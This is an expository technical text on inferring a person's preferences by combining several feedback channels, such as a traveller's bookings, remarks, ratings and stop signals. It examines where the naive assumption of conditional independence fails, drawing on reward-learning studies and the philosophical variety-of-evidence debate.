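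Lin and colleagues applied a pragmatic model to their flight-booking game. To assign probabilities to sentences, they needed a list of alternatives, for which they used short sentences without digits from their training data. They tested how often the inferred preferences picked out the right flight from new sets of three. The accuracy was 52.8% when they read the words only as identifying a flight, 57.8% when they read them only as describing a preference, and 59.1% with an equal mixture of the two. Most of the mixture's gain over the first reading thus came from treating the words as descriptions. Picking the better of the two pure readings each time, with hindsight, would have given 62.9%.

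### One formula for many kinds of feedback

Jeon and colleagues proposed treating almost any feedback as a Boltzmann-rational choice, even when nobody gave the person an explicit set of options. They call this reward-rational implicit choice. The observer specifies the set of options and a grounding function, ψ, which maps each option to robot behaviour that has a reward. The formula then uses r(ψ(c)) in place of r(c), or the average reward if an option corresponds to several behaviours.

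| Feedback | Options | Grounding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The chosen behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Everything the person could have demonstrated | The demonstrated behaviour itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given the robot | The robot's planned path, bent smoothly to fit the push |
| Switching off | Switch off or do nothing | Off: the path so far, then standing still. Nothing: the path as planned |
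| Language | Every instruction in use for the task | An equal mixture of all behaviours consistent with the instruction |

Switching a robot off amounts here to a comparison between stopping and carrying on, even though it looks like very sparse feedback. If a traveller cancels a booking program just before it buys a flight, the cancellation indicates that this flight is probably worse for the traveller than no flight, but gives no direct information about the other flights.

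The language row uses a literal grounding, but the result is pragmatic because the formula compares the instruction with others the person could have given. Jeon and colleagues give the example "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey it, but someone who wanted the robot to stay still would have said so. For the traveller's three sentences, the formula gives "a morning flight" a likelihood of 0.24 for price and 0.32 for comfort. These again slightly favour comfort, but they differ from the likelihoods for the speaker who only wants to identify a flight.

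With every channel in the same form, Jeon and colleagues combine n observations by multiplying:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = ∏ᵢ [exp(βᵢ × r(ψᵢ(cᵢ))) / Σ exp(βᵢ × r(ψᵢ(c)))],

where each sum runs over the options c in Cᵢ. They state the condition for this: "If each observation is conditionally independent given the reward". The equation is naive Bayes updating with a Boltzmann likelihood for each channel. Writing the channels in a common form does nothing to make the condition true. If the words only name the flight already booked, for example, their options and grounding depend on the action. The equation also ignores what a person reveals by choosing one kind of feedback over another, which Jeon and colleagues model as a choice in its own right.

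### When one channel outweighs the rest

Each channel in the equation has its own βᵢ, and a wrong value can badly distort the result even when the channels are independent. Suppose the traveller books the cheap flight with β = 1, which gives odds of 4:1 for price. On another day, an app prompts the traveller to pick the better of the cheap flight and one of the roomy ones. The traveller, barely looking at the screen, taps the roomy one. We assume the true β for these taps is 0.2.

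| β assumed for the tap | Taps roomy if price | Taps roomy if comfort | Ratio for comfort | Odds after booking and tap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 1.3 | 3:1 for price |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.67 | 6.1 | 1.5:1 for comfort |
| 3 | 0.002 | 0.89 | 486 | 120:1 for comfort |

At the correct value of β, the tap slightly weakens the case for price, but at β = 1 it reverses the conclusion. At β = 3, it would take five independent bookings of the cheap flight to outweigh one careless tap.

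Researchers have often set β to 1 or to another fixed value for every channel. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested how this affects reward learning, using simulated people in small grid worlds. For a single kind of feedback, overestimating β did much more damage than underestimating it. If a person picks an option that is worse than the best by d, the likelihood of the person's true reward is at most exp(−β × d), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises. For the tap, d is 2.1 if the traveller cares about price, and exp(−3 × 2.1) is about 0.002. Underestimating β makes the observer less confident, but if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward still fits the data at least as well as any other.

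They advise erring on the low side when no accurate estimate of β is available. This is less safe with several channels, because giving too little weight to a reliable channel gives an unreliable one too much influence over the decision. In one of their simulations, the true values of β were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stop signals. Assuming 1 for all three made comparisons seem less useful than they were, so the robot chose worse questions to ask. Even when β was the same for every kind of feedback, the most informative kind depended on its value. Demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were reliable, and less informative when they were unreliable.

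To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues gave people a known reward to aim for, then found the β that best explained their behaviour. In a study with seven users, fitting β improved on the default for demonstrations, which involved slippery controls, and did no harm for comparisons, which were easy. The study is tiny, and a company can't easily tell a traveller what to want just to calibrate β. In simulations, fitting β helped when people's errors came from short-sightedness but not when they came from overestimating the chance of good outcomes.

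### Language models as a source of likelihoods

Real travellers don't choose their words from a list of three sentences. A language model can estimate the likelihood of other wording, because it assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. The observer can describe a price-minded traveller to the model, find the probability it gives to what the real traveller said, and then do the same for a comfort-minded one.

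However, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* that these probabilities are often sensitive to irrelevant features such as typos and the length of the text. A long or misspelt message is improbable under every preference, and this cancels out if it lowers the probability by the same factor for each. But small differences between preferences multiply with each token. If the description of a price-minded traveller makes each token of a message 5% more probable, perhaps because the two are written in a similar style, the likelihood ratio for 30 tokens is 1.05³⁰, or about 4.3, which is as strong as the evidence from the booking. For 100 tokens, it is over 130.

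One solution is to turn the text into something simpler before calculating a likelihood. *QuickLAP* (2025), a method for semi-autonomous machines, learns from physical corrections and spoken remarks. The paper says that modelling how people produce free-form remarks is "not feasible", so language models identify the features a remark concerns and convert it into a proposed change to the estimated preference. The exact chain rule requires the probability of the remark given both the preference and the person's correction. The method replaces this with a likelihood for the proposed change, whose formula omits the correction.

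*Preference Estimation via Opponent Modeling in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (2026) reduces a negotiator's message to a signal, such as a preference for one issue. The likelihood of that signal under a hypothesis about the negotiator's priorities is the issue's share of the total weight. If price has 60% of the weight under one hypothesis and 20% under another, a stated preference for price has a likelihood ratio of 3. The method then multiplies the signal's likelihood by the likelihood of the negotiator's numerical offer, under an explicit naive Bayes assumption made "for simplicity".

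In *Where and What*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) build a shopping assistant on a language model that also takes images. They use the model's own probabilities for a structured summary of each conversation turn instead of the raw text. For each item in a shop, the assistant compares the probability of the summary if the customer wants the item with its probability if the customer doesn't. Both probabilities take earlier turns into account, as the chain rule requires. On one set of shopping dialogues, the assistant's first choice was right 38.75% of the time, against 31.88% without this step. The gain is evidence that the likelihood ratios rank items usefully, which they could do even if their sizes were badly wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the method inherits calibration problems from the underlying model.

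A simpler approach is to ask the language model how well a hypothesis fits. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) does this for a guessing game about animals. The model answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an animal fits all the questions and answers so far, and the probability of "Yes" is the animal's score. Models that reason before answering state the probability in words instead. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ask for a score from 0 to 10, where 5 means that the user's answers neither support nor contradict the hypothesis. Their assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences on a simulated household task, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask clarifying questions.

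These scores avoid the problem with text length, but they aren't strictly likelihoods. When the observer asks whether a hypothesis fits, the answer is close to a literal reading and may not reflect that a price-minded traveller would probably have used other words. This matters less in a guessing game, where the animal determines the answers. The scale is also arbitrary. Scores of 10 and 5 give a ratio of 2:1 if the observer uses them as weights, but 148:1 if the observer treats them as natural logarithms of likelihoods. But the model can score a whole conversation at once, so the observer doesn't have to multiply the answers together as if they were independent.

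*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with exact Bayesian updating. The models saw a user choose one of three flights in each of several rounds and had to recommend the next. A model trained on the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian matched them 84% of the time. One trained on the users' true choices matched them 69% of the time, and the untrained model was close to the one in three expected by chance. The main tests used Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, so the poor result without training may not apply to today's much larger models. The trained models also put more probability on the flight they ranked highest than the ideal Bayesian did, and the researchers had to raise the Bayesian's β to 4 for a fair comparison. A likelihood that was overconfident in this way would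 carry too much weight when multiplied with others, as the careless tap did.

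## Systems that combine several kinds of evidence, and what they measured

Several systems multiply evidence from different channels, and in most tests two or more channels worked better than one. These tests differ in how much they show about the independence assumption, because it was true when a program simulated each channel separately but may have been false when one person supplied every channel.

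### Four kinds of feedback from a simulated person

MAVRL, from Baur and colleagues, learns one reward function from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals by multiplying their likelihoods. It models demonstrations and comparisons with the Boltzmann formula, but ratings and stop signals need their own models.

For ratings, the model assumes that a person's satisfaction with an outcome equals its reward, r, plus random noise. Cutpoints, written ψ, divide the scale of satisfaction into bands, and the person reports the band they are in. The probability of rating k is

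P(rating = k | r) = F(ψₖ − r) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − r),

where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The lowest band has no lower limit and the highest has no upper limit. The bands can have different widths, so the step from 2 to 3 needn't mean as much as the step from 4 to 5.

Suppose the traveller rates the cheap flight as poor, fair or good, with cutpoints at 0 and 2. As before, the flight's reward is 2.1 for a price-minded traveller and 0 for a comfort-minded one.

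| Rating of the cheap flight | Cares most about price | Cares most about comfort | Likelihood ratio for price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.11 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| Fair | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| Good | 0.52 | 0.12 | 4.4 |

A rating of "good" is about as strong as the evidence from the booking, while "fair" is almost no evidence either way.

For stops, the model imagines a supervisor who watches a program act and becomes more likely to intervene as its mistakes mount up. The size of a mistake is the difference in value between the best available action and the one the program took. The running total, M, is the mistake at this step plus a fraction ρ of the previous total. If the supervisor hasn't intervened yet, the probability of a stop at this step is

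h = 1 − exp(−λ × M),

where λ measures how strict the supervisor is. The likelihood of a stop at step 3 is the probability of no stop at steps 1 and 2, multiplied by h at step 3.

Baur and colleagues set ρ to 0.1 in their simulations, so old mistakes fade quickly. If λ is 1 and the program makes one mistake, of size 1, at step 2, then h is 0 at step 1, 0.63 at step 2 and 0.10 at step 3. The likelihood of a stop is 0.63 at step 2 and 0.37 × 0.10, or about 0.04, at step 3. If the program made no mistakes under a given reward function, a stop has zero probability under that function. Taken literally, the formula means that one accidental press of the button can rule out the true reward function, however much other evidence supports it.

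It is easy to multiply these likelihoods for one candidate reward function. The posterior requires the same calculation for every possible reward function, which is rarely feasible. MAVRL therefore looks for the best approximation of a simple form, a technique known as variational inference. A neural network takes a situation and an action and returns a bell curve for the reward, with a mean and a width. Training adjusts the network to increase

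(average log-likelihood of the feedback, for rewards drawn from the curves) − (distance of the curves from the prior).

This quantity is largest when the curves are as close to the exact posterior as their simple form allows. (MAVRL also has a term that keeps the rewards consistent with the estimated long-run values of actions.) Each kind of feedback adds its own term to the log-likelihood. Baur and colleagues see an advantage in not having to choose weights for these terms. But without weights, the formula can't reduce the influence of one kind of feedback that repeats another.

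They tried weights from 0.001 to 2 on the distance from the prior and kept the one that performed best. A weight below 1 makes the curves narrower than Bayes' theorem would, so their widths may not be a reliable measure of uncertainty even if the channels are independent.

The tests used three small grids and three standard control tasks: swinging a jointed pendulum (Acrobot), balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and landing a spacecraft (LunarLander). Scores are scaled so that 100 equals the performance of a program trained on the true reward and 0 equals that of random behaviour.

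| Task | Comparisons only | Demonstrations only | Ratings only | Stops only | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

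All four kinds of evidence together did better than any single kind on the grids, but not on the control tasks. On the grids, the joint estimate was also closer to the true reward, at a distance of 0.38 to 0.52, compared with 0.41 to 0.62 for the best single kind on each grid. Equivalent reward functions have a distance of 0 on this measure.

Much of the joint learner's advantage on the grids seems to have come from having more data. It had 385 pieces of feedback (64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 stops and one demonstration), while a learner with only comparisons had 64. When Baur and colleagues gave every learner 64 pieces in total, combining all four kinds scored 61.9, 52.9 and 46.3 on the three grids, against 61.6, 70.0 and 74.5 for the best single kind. Combining all four therefore gave almost no gain on the first grid and lower scores on the other two. Some kinds of feedback do complement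 each other, since demonstrations and ratings as a pair still reached 99.1 and 88.2 on the first two grids.

All of this feedback came from a program that knew the true reward. It drew each comparison, rating and stop separately at random from formulas like those above, and generated each demonstration by sampling a run of a Boltzmann-rational policy. The simulated person had no moods and no memory of earlier answers, so the channels were conditionally independent by construction. The scores therefore measure only how well multiplying the likelihoods works when the independence assumption is true.

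Baur and colleagues tested what happens when the simulated person is less reliable than the learner assumes. When they corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stops, the joint learner kept at least 90% of its score on every grid. When they corrupted the demonstrations, it kept only 38%, 50% and 77%. In that test the true β for demonstrations was 0.1 and the learner assumed 10, so the demonstrations outweighed the other channels, as the careless tap did. Even when they corrupted all four channels at once, they corrupted each one separately. Three sound channels can compensate for a bad one whose errors are independent of theirs, but not for an error that all four share, such as one caused by the person's bad mood.

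### Multiplying and averaging

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained a separate reward model on each of six kinds of simulated feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar situations, and comparisons between such groups. They then averaged the models' predictions. They also tried a weighted average that gave less influence to the more uncertain models.

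On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the combination matched the best single kind of feedback, but on a two-legged walker it did no better than the average single kind. A simple average gives good and poor models equal weight, and in preliminary trials, combinations improved when the researchers left out corrections, the weakest kind of feedback.

Separately trained models also produce rewards in different units, so Metz and colleagues had to rescale the predictions in those trials before averaging them. Multiplying likelihoods avoids this problem, because every channel refers to the same reward function. Baur and colleagues tried averaging on four of their own tasks, and it scored lower than the joint learner on each, with 54.9 on the cliff grid, 94.1 on the sparse grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 on LunarLander.

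However, averaging protects against double counting. Metz and colleagues used the same expert runs twice, once as demonstrations and once as corrections of worse runs. Multiplying the two likelihoods would treat each run as two pieces of evidence, whereas averaging two models that have learned the same thing leaves the result unchanged. Similarly, the booking and the remark are worth 6 decibans each, so their average is 6. This is correct if the remark only names the flight. If the remark describes the preference independently of the booking, the correct total is 12, and averaging discards half the evidence.

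Double counting is also impossible if feedback works as a strict constraint, because repeating a constraint rules out no further reward functions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Boltzmann models and lets β grow without limit. Each piece of feedback then rules out every reward function under which the person would have chosen wrongly. But a single mistake by the person can eliminate the true reward function.

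Larian and colleagues used these constraints to compare kinds of feedback. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations left the smallest range of possible rewards, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons left the smallest range.

### A plan behind the words and the moves

People often speak and act in pursuit of the same plan, so we can expect their words and actions to be related. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modelled this in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, using a grid of locked doors and coloured keys. A human and a robot work together so that the human can pick up one of four gems. At the start, the human gives an instruction such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" An observer hears the instruction, watches both of them move, and must infer which gem they are trying to get.

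In the model, the goal determines a joint plan, and the plan produces both the instruction and the moves. The moves follow the Boltzmann formula. For the instruction, the program works out the best sequence of moves and picks out those worth mentioning, such as unlocking a door. A small version of GPT-3 then supplies the probability that someone with those moves in mind would use the words that the human used. The posterior is

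P(goal | words, moves) ∝ P(goal) × P(words | plan) × ∏ P(move | plan).

The program computes only one plan for each goal, so knowing the goal means knowing the plan. P(words | plan) is therefore the same as P(words | goal), and the formula is a naive product. If there were several possible plans per goal, the shared plan would normally make words and moves dependent given the goal.

Ying and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with an instruction and a sequence of moves. They recruited 120 participants and showed the instructions to half of them. At four or five points in each scenario, participants selected the gems they thought were likely to be the goal. The correlation between the model's probabilities and the participants' average judgements was 0.965 for those who saw the instructions and 0.925 for those who did not. A model that ignored the instructions had a correlation of 0.87 with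 the average judgements of participants who had seen them. The researchers chose the level of noise in the moves that gave the best fit, though the correlation stayed high over a wide range of levels.

The instruction helped most at the start. Before anyone had moved, it raised the model's average probability for the true gem from 0.25 to 0.64, and the participants' from 0.23 to 0.51. By the end, the moves had revealed so much that every average was above 0.9, with or without the instruction.

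The agreement is impressive, but human judgement is a poor standard for detecting double counting. If people also treat overlapping words and moves as separate evidence, a model that does the same will fit their judgements well. A high correlation also doesn't rule out exaggeration, because a model whose probabilities were consistently more extreme than people's could still have a correlation close to 1.

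Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, developed this model into an assistant called CLIPS. The human can speak at any point, and the assistant has to help as well as guess the goal. It also considers more than one plan for each goal. In the gridworld it allows for four sets of costs, since the human might find moving about more of an effort than the robot does, or might prefer to open doors personally. The words and moves are independent given the plan, but the observer doesn't know the plan and has to add up the possibilities:

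P(words, moves | goal) = Σ P(plan | goal) × P(words | plan) × P(moves | plan).

This generally differs from the naive product. Suppose half the people who want the red gem like to delegate. Of these, 80% stand and wait and 90% ask the robot for a key. Of the other half, 20% wait and 10% ask. Overall, half of those who want the gem wait and half ask, so the naive product predicts that 25% do both. The true share is 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 37%.

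CLIPS also updates the probabilities of 33 possible values of β as it observes a person's moves. Odd moves make the lower values more probable, which gives the person's later moves less weight. So one person's moves are not independent given the goal either.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn against counting the assistant's own behaviour as evidence. If an assistant assumes that its moves follow the human's plan, and it has stood still so far, it may conclude that the human wants something that requires no help. CLIPS excludes its own moves from the evidence about the goal.

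They tested CLIPS on 30 gridworld problems and on 25 problems in VirtualHome, a simulated household with tasks such as setting the table.

| Average probability given to the true goal | Gridworld | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Words and moves | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

One hundred people who judged the gridworld problems gave the true goal an average probability of 0.67. CLIPS's probabilities had a correlation of 0.93 with theirs. Assistants that used only words or only moves needed plans 26% to 68% longer than CLIPS's to reach the human's goal.

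The researchers didn't test a naive product of words and moves, so the results don't show how much CLIPS gained by allowing for different plans. Its gain over words alone may come just from having a second kind of evidence. In VirtualHome they used a single set of costs, which removed that link between words and moves, and the second kind of evidence helped at least as much there as in the gridworld.

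Some of the VirtualHome problems had two instructions, such as "Can you get the plates?" followed by "Bring the bowls too!" The model calculates the probability of the second instruction from the plan and the current state of the room, without using the first. The word "too" would be odd if nobody had asked for anything yet, so the two instructions are dependent even given the plan.

### Messages from real teachers

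The researchers wrote the instructions in both of those studies. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) let people write whatever they liked. In each of 104 pairs, a learner played ten rounds, steering a robot around a screen to collect coloured shapes, and a teacher who knew the value of each shape sent chat messages after every round. Praise or criticism appeared in 63% of rounds, descriptions of which shapes were good or bad in 34%, and statements of what the learner should have done in 6%.

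The researchers' program turns each remark into a sentiment score and a list of the features it concerns. "I think Yellow is bad" scores −16 and concerns yellow. "Keep it up excellent" scores +17 and concerns whatever the learner has just collected. The second remark depends on what the learner did, but this doesn't undermine the inference, because the learner's action isn't evidence of the teacher's preference and the likelihood takes it into account.

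The program then estimates the value of each feature by Bayesian linear regression, in which the sentiment score equals the value of the features concerned plus random noise with a variance of 0.5. The standard deviation of each feature's value starts at 5. One remark about yellow reduces it to 0.70 for that feature, and a second reduces it to 0.50.

The program splits messages at punctuation marks and treats each part as a separate observation. If a teacher wrote "Yellow is bad! Avoid yellow!", the program would double count evidence within a single channel, because it would treat the two parts as independent reports even though the second adds little to the first.

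Sumers and colleagues then paired 148 new participants with three versions of the learner. The best version also assumed that features the teacher didn't mention were unimportant. On average it earned 42.8% of the highest possible score, compared with 34.7% for the version without this assumption and 35.0% for a neural network. Human learners earned 44.3%, but they could see their scores. So a learner can do well while treating every fragment as independent, perhaps because the game rewards it for choosing the right shapes regardless of how confident it is.

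One of their comparisons suggests that messages from the same teacher overlap. The best version scored 38.2% when it learned from the recorded messages of one teacher at a time, and 52.5% when each message came from a teacher picked at random. Ten messages from one person may well contain less information than ten from different people. But the two tests used different levels of the game, and one teacher's peculiar wording could also have lowered the first score.

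Real ratings are also less consistent than simulated ones. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated the behaviour of simulated robots. A simulated teacher would give similar ratings to runs with similar true rewards, but these people often did not. This did little harm to learning from ratings alone. In a system with several channels, the cause of the inconsistency would matter. If tiredness made a participant both rate some runs more harshly and make harsher remarks, the ratings and remarks would be dependent given the preference.

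*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a test in which 12 people gave a robot corrections in words. The robot had learned the intended reward by the end of the corrections, but the accompanying demonstrations came from experts. A participant's tiredness or misunderstanding could affect the words but not the demonstrations, so the test left out an important source of dependence.

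### Accuracy and calibration

Tests of these systems mostly measured how well a program acted, how close it came to the true reward, or how well it agreed with people. None of them checked calibration (whether stated probabilities match how often the predictions come true) when the channels were known to be correlated given the preference.

Ying and colleagues came closest, with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 for the true gem, 0 for the others). Lower scores are better. Before the first move, the model scored 0.09 with the instruction and 0.19 without it. But the score depends on how much information the evidence contains as well as on calibration, so a large improvement can hide some overconfidence.

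Suppose the traveller's words only name the flight. Among travellers who book the cheapest flight and say "the cheapest one", an observer who gives "price" the correct probability of 0.80 has an expected Brier score of 0.16, while one who uses the naive 0.94 has an expected score of 0.18. In the gridworld study, the model's scores before the first move had a standard deviation of 0.06 across scenarios, so 20 scenarios would be unlikely to reveal a difference of 0.02. A test that counted only correct guesses would show no difference, because both observers guess "price" every time.

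## Why a person's actions and words are correlated

The naive product goes wrong when something other than the preference connects a booking with a remark. In a dependence diagram, this connection is a path between the two that stays open once the observer knows the preference. Such paths are common because people talk about what they are doing, and whatever affects how they act on a given day often also affects what they say.

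### Words that refer to actions

The most direct path is an arrow from the action to the words, as when a remark names the flight. Lin and colleagues mix remarks of this kind with descriptions of the preference, and α is the weight on naming the flight:

P(words | flight, θ) = α × P(words | flight) + (1 − α) × P(words | θ).

With α = 0.5, a price-minded traveller who has booked the cheapest flight says "the cheapest one" with probability 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.675. For a comfort-minded traveller, the probability is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.45. The remark therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 after the booking, and the correct odds are 6:1.

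A person may also announce part of a plan before carrying it out. In the CLIPS model of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, for example, a person may say "I'm getting the blue key, can you open the green door?" If there are several ways to reach the same gem, the people who mention the blue key are the ones who fetch it. An observer who has heard the sentence therefore learns little more from seeing the person fetch the key.

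Some remarks are ambiguous without the action that accompanies them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention someone who asks "Can you hold that door?" after walking past one door and while heading towards another. The request alone is equally likely whichever door the person wants to use. The person's direction alone may be weak evidence, because they could be about to pass the second door too. Together, the request and the direction leave little doubt that the person means the second door. An observer who multiplied the separate likelihoods would give the request a likelihood ratio of 1, so it would add nothing to the evidence from walking, and the observer would end up underconfident.

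### Budgets, moods and false beliefs

A third quantity may influence both the action and the words. The diagram shows it as a point with an arrow to each. Knowing the preference does not block the path through this point.

Suppose 20% of comfort-minded travellers are short of money this month. They act and talk like price-minded travellers, booking the cheapest flight with probability 0.8 and saying "the cheapest one" with probability 0.6. The other 80% do these things with probabilities of only 0.05 and 0.0375. The averages for all comfort-minded travellers are 0.2 and 0.15, exactly as in the original example. But the share who do both is

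0.2 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.0375 = 0.0975,

which is more than three times the naive 0.03. If budgets make no difference to price-minded travellers, the correct odds are 0.48 / 0.0975, or about 4.9:1. This is close to the answer for a remark that only names the flight, although here the remark could come days after the booking, in a conversation about something else.

A mood, a habit or a false belief about the options can have the same effect. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) models a character whose goals and beliefs guide its plans and actions. An observer in the model assigns a probability to each combination of goal, belief and plan instead of assuming that the character knows the facts.

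A traveller who cares most about comfort may book the cheapest flight and call it perfect, wrongly believing that it has the most legroom. An observer who knows the flight is cramped would count the booking and the remark as two pieces of evidence that the traveller cares about price, although both result from the same mistake. If the traveller adds "and so much legroom!", an observer who considers the traveller's beliefs can infer the mistake, and the booking becomes evidence that the traveller cares about comfort. An observer who only multiplies separate likelihoods would count the legroom remark as one piece of evidence for comfort, partly offsetting the two for price.

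### Unknown reliability

Carelessness is another shared cause. A half-asleep traveller may both choose flights and answer questions badly. If the observer doesn't know how reliable the traveller is, each answer is evidence about the traveller's reliability as well as the preference, so it affects how much weight the observer should give the other answers.

Philosophers of science have studied this problem for measuring instruments. They start from the variety-of-evidence thesis, the view that more varied supporting evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly than less varied evidence (Hartmann and Bovens, 2001, *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis and the Reliability of Instruments*). On the simplest version of the thesis, two people who agree provide better evidence than one person who gives the same answer twice. Fitelson's *A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (2000)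 outlines a theory of independent support, inspired partly by the philosopher C. S. Peirce.

Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, showed that this can be false. In their model, a source is reliable with probability r, and a reliable source always reports the truth. An unreliable source says yes with probability a, whatever the truth is. In the simplest case, the source reports directly on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, one source says yes twice with probability r + (1 − r) × a². If the hypothesis is false, only an unreliable source can say yes, so the probability is (1 − r) × a². The likelihood ratios are therefore

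one source, two yeses: 1 + r / [(1 − r) × a²]

two sources, one yes each: (1 + r / [(1 − r) × a])².

| Likelihood ratio for the hypothesis | r = a = 0.5 | r = a = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 3 | 2.1 |
| Two yeses from one source | 5 | 12.1 |
| One yes from each of two sources | 9 | 4.5 |

To find out when repetition wins, subtract 1 from each formula and multiply by a² × (1 − r) / r. This leaves 1 for one source and 2a + r / (1 − r) for two, so repetition gives stronger evidence when

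2a + r / (1 − r) < 1.

Bovens and Hartmann write the same condition as (1 − a) × (1 − r) > 1/2, where the left-hand side is the probability that a source is unreliable and answers no. Repetition is therefore the stronger evidence when the observer thought beforehand that the source was more likely than not to be unreliable and answer no.

This happens because agreement also raises trust in the source. If r = a = 0.1 and the hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.5, a single yes raises the probability that the source is reliable from 0.10 to 0.36. A second yes from the same source raises it to 0.85, because an unreliable source would say yes twice only one time in a hundred. If the second yes comes from someone else, trust in each source reaches only 0.43. With r = a = 0.5, an unreliable source would say yes twice a quarter of the time, so two yeses from one source raise trust in it only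 from 0.50 to 0.67. In that case, a yes from a second source supports the hypothesis more than another yes from the first.

An observer who hears one person twice and multiplies the ratios gets the answer that would be correct for two different people. For one person, that answer is too high in the first column (9 instead of 5) and too low in the second (4.5 instead of 12.1). The dependence factors are 0.56 and 2.7.

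Repeated reports from one source can also be stronger evidence than reports from different sources when they concern something that is only probably connected with the hypothesis. In one of Bovens and Hartmann's examples, a reliable source detects a sign that is present with probability 0.9 if the hypothesis is true and 0.1 if it is false. With r = a = 0.2 and a prior of 0.5, two positive reports from one source raise the probability of the hypothesis to 0.80, while positive reports from two sources raise it to 0.77. The two reports from one source are better evidence even though they are more strongly correlated: after one positive report, the probability of another is 0.51 from the same source and 0.30 from a new one. Bovens and Hartmann point out that the usual Bayesian argument for varied evidence assumes that a true hypothesis guarantees the evidence. Under that assumption, reports can't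 be correlated when the hypothesis is true, and correlation among them when it is false can only weaken their support for the hypothesis.

A second yes, to a different question, can even weaken the case for a hypothesis. Suppose a travel agency asks customers whether they buy lounge passes and whether they pay for early boarding. Half of all customers don't read the questions and say yes to each with probability 0.9. Among those who do read them, 30% of the comfort-minded and 5% of the price-minded say yes to each question, independently given the preference. Starting from even odds, one yes gives odds of 1.26:1 that the customer is comfort-minded, and a second lowers them to 1.11:1. Multiplying the separate ratios would instead give 1.6:1. The probability that the customer read the questions falls from 0.50 to 0.16 after one yes and to 0.05 after two, because two yeses are much more typical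 of someone who isn't reading.

### Sources with a fixed bias

These results depend heavily on what an unreliable source does. Claveau's *The independence condition in the variety-of-evidence thesis* (2013) objects to treating it as a randomiser and proposes a systematic bias instead. An unreliable source then either always says yes, with probability a, or always says no. A second yes from the same source to the same question adds nothing, because any source that says yes once will say it again. For r = a = 0.1, two yeses from one source have a likelihood ratio of 2.1, the same as one yes, while a yes from each of two separate sources still gives 4.5. Under this assumption, two yeses from fully separate sources are always stronger evidence than two from one source.

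The thesis fails in a different way when sources can be partly independent, because making them slightly more independent may reduce the support for the hypothesis. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier note that this happened in the earlier model only if a source was at least 82% likely to be unreliable. They then let sources report on different signs of the hypothesis, and find that the thesis can fail even when sources are probably reliable.

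As an example of their formulas, suppose two assistants each have a 90% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable assistant has a 90% chance of being one who always says yes. Suppose also that 1% of comfort-minded travellers and 0.1% of price-minded travellers hire a chauffeur, and the same percentages buy a lounge pass. If both assistants report that the traveller hired a chauffeur, the likelihood ratio for comfort is 1.96. If one reports the chauffeur and the other reports the lounge pass, it is only 1.19. In this case, two reports of the same purchase are stronger evidence than reports of two different purchases, because a single report of something so rare is probably a false alarm, but two assistants are unlikely to raise the same false alarm separately.

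Osimani and Landes allow reliable sources to make random errors, and biased sources to respond to the truth some of the time. In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, they explain that repeated evidence from one source then supports a hypothesis more than evidence from different sources exactly when biased sources have a higher likelihood ratio than reliable ones, however likely bias is. Their full paper, *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, concludes that the thesis fails over a considerably smaller area than in the earlier models, and that it holds in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased.

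Both kinds of unreliability seem plausible in people. Someone who taps the screen without looking resembles a randomiser, so consistent taps are a reason to think they were looking. Someone who wants to please the travel agent has a fixed bias, so ten polite yeses from them may be no stronger evidence than one.

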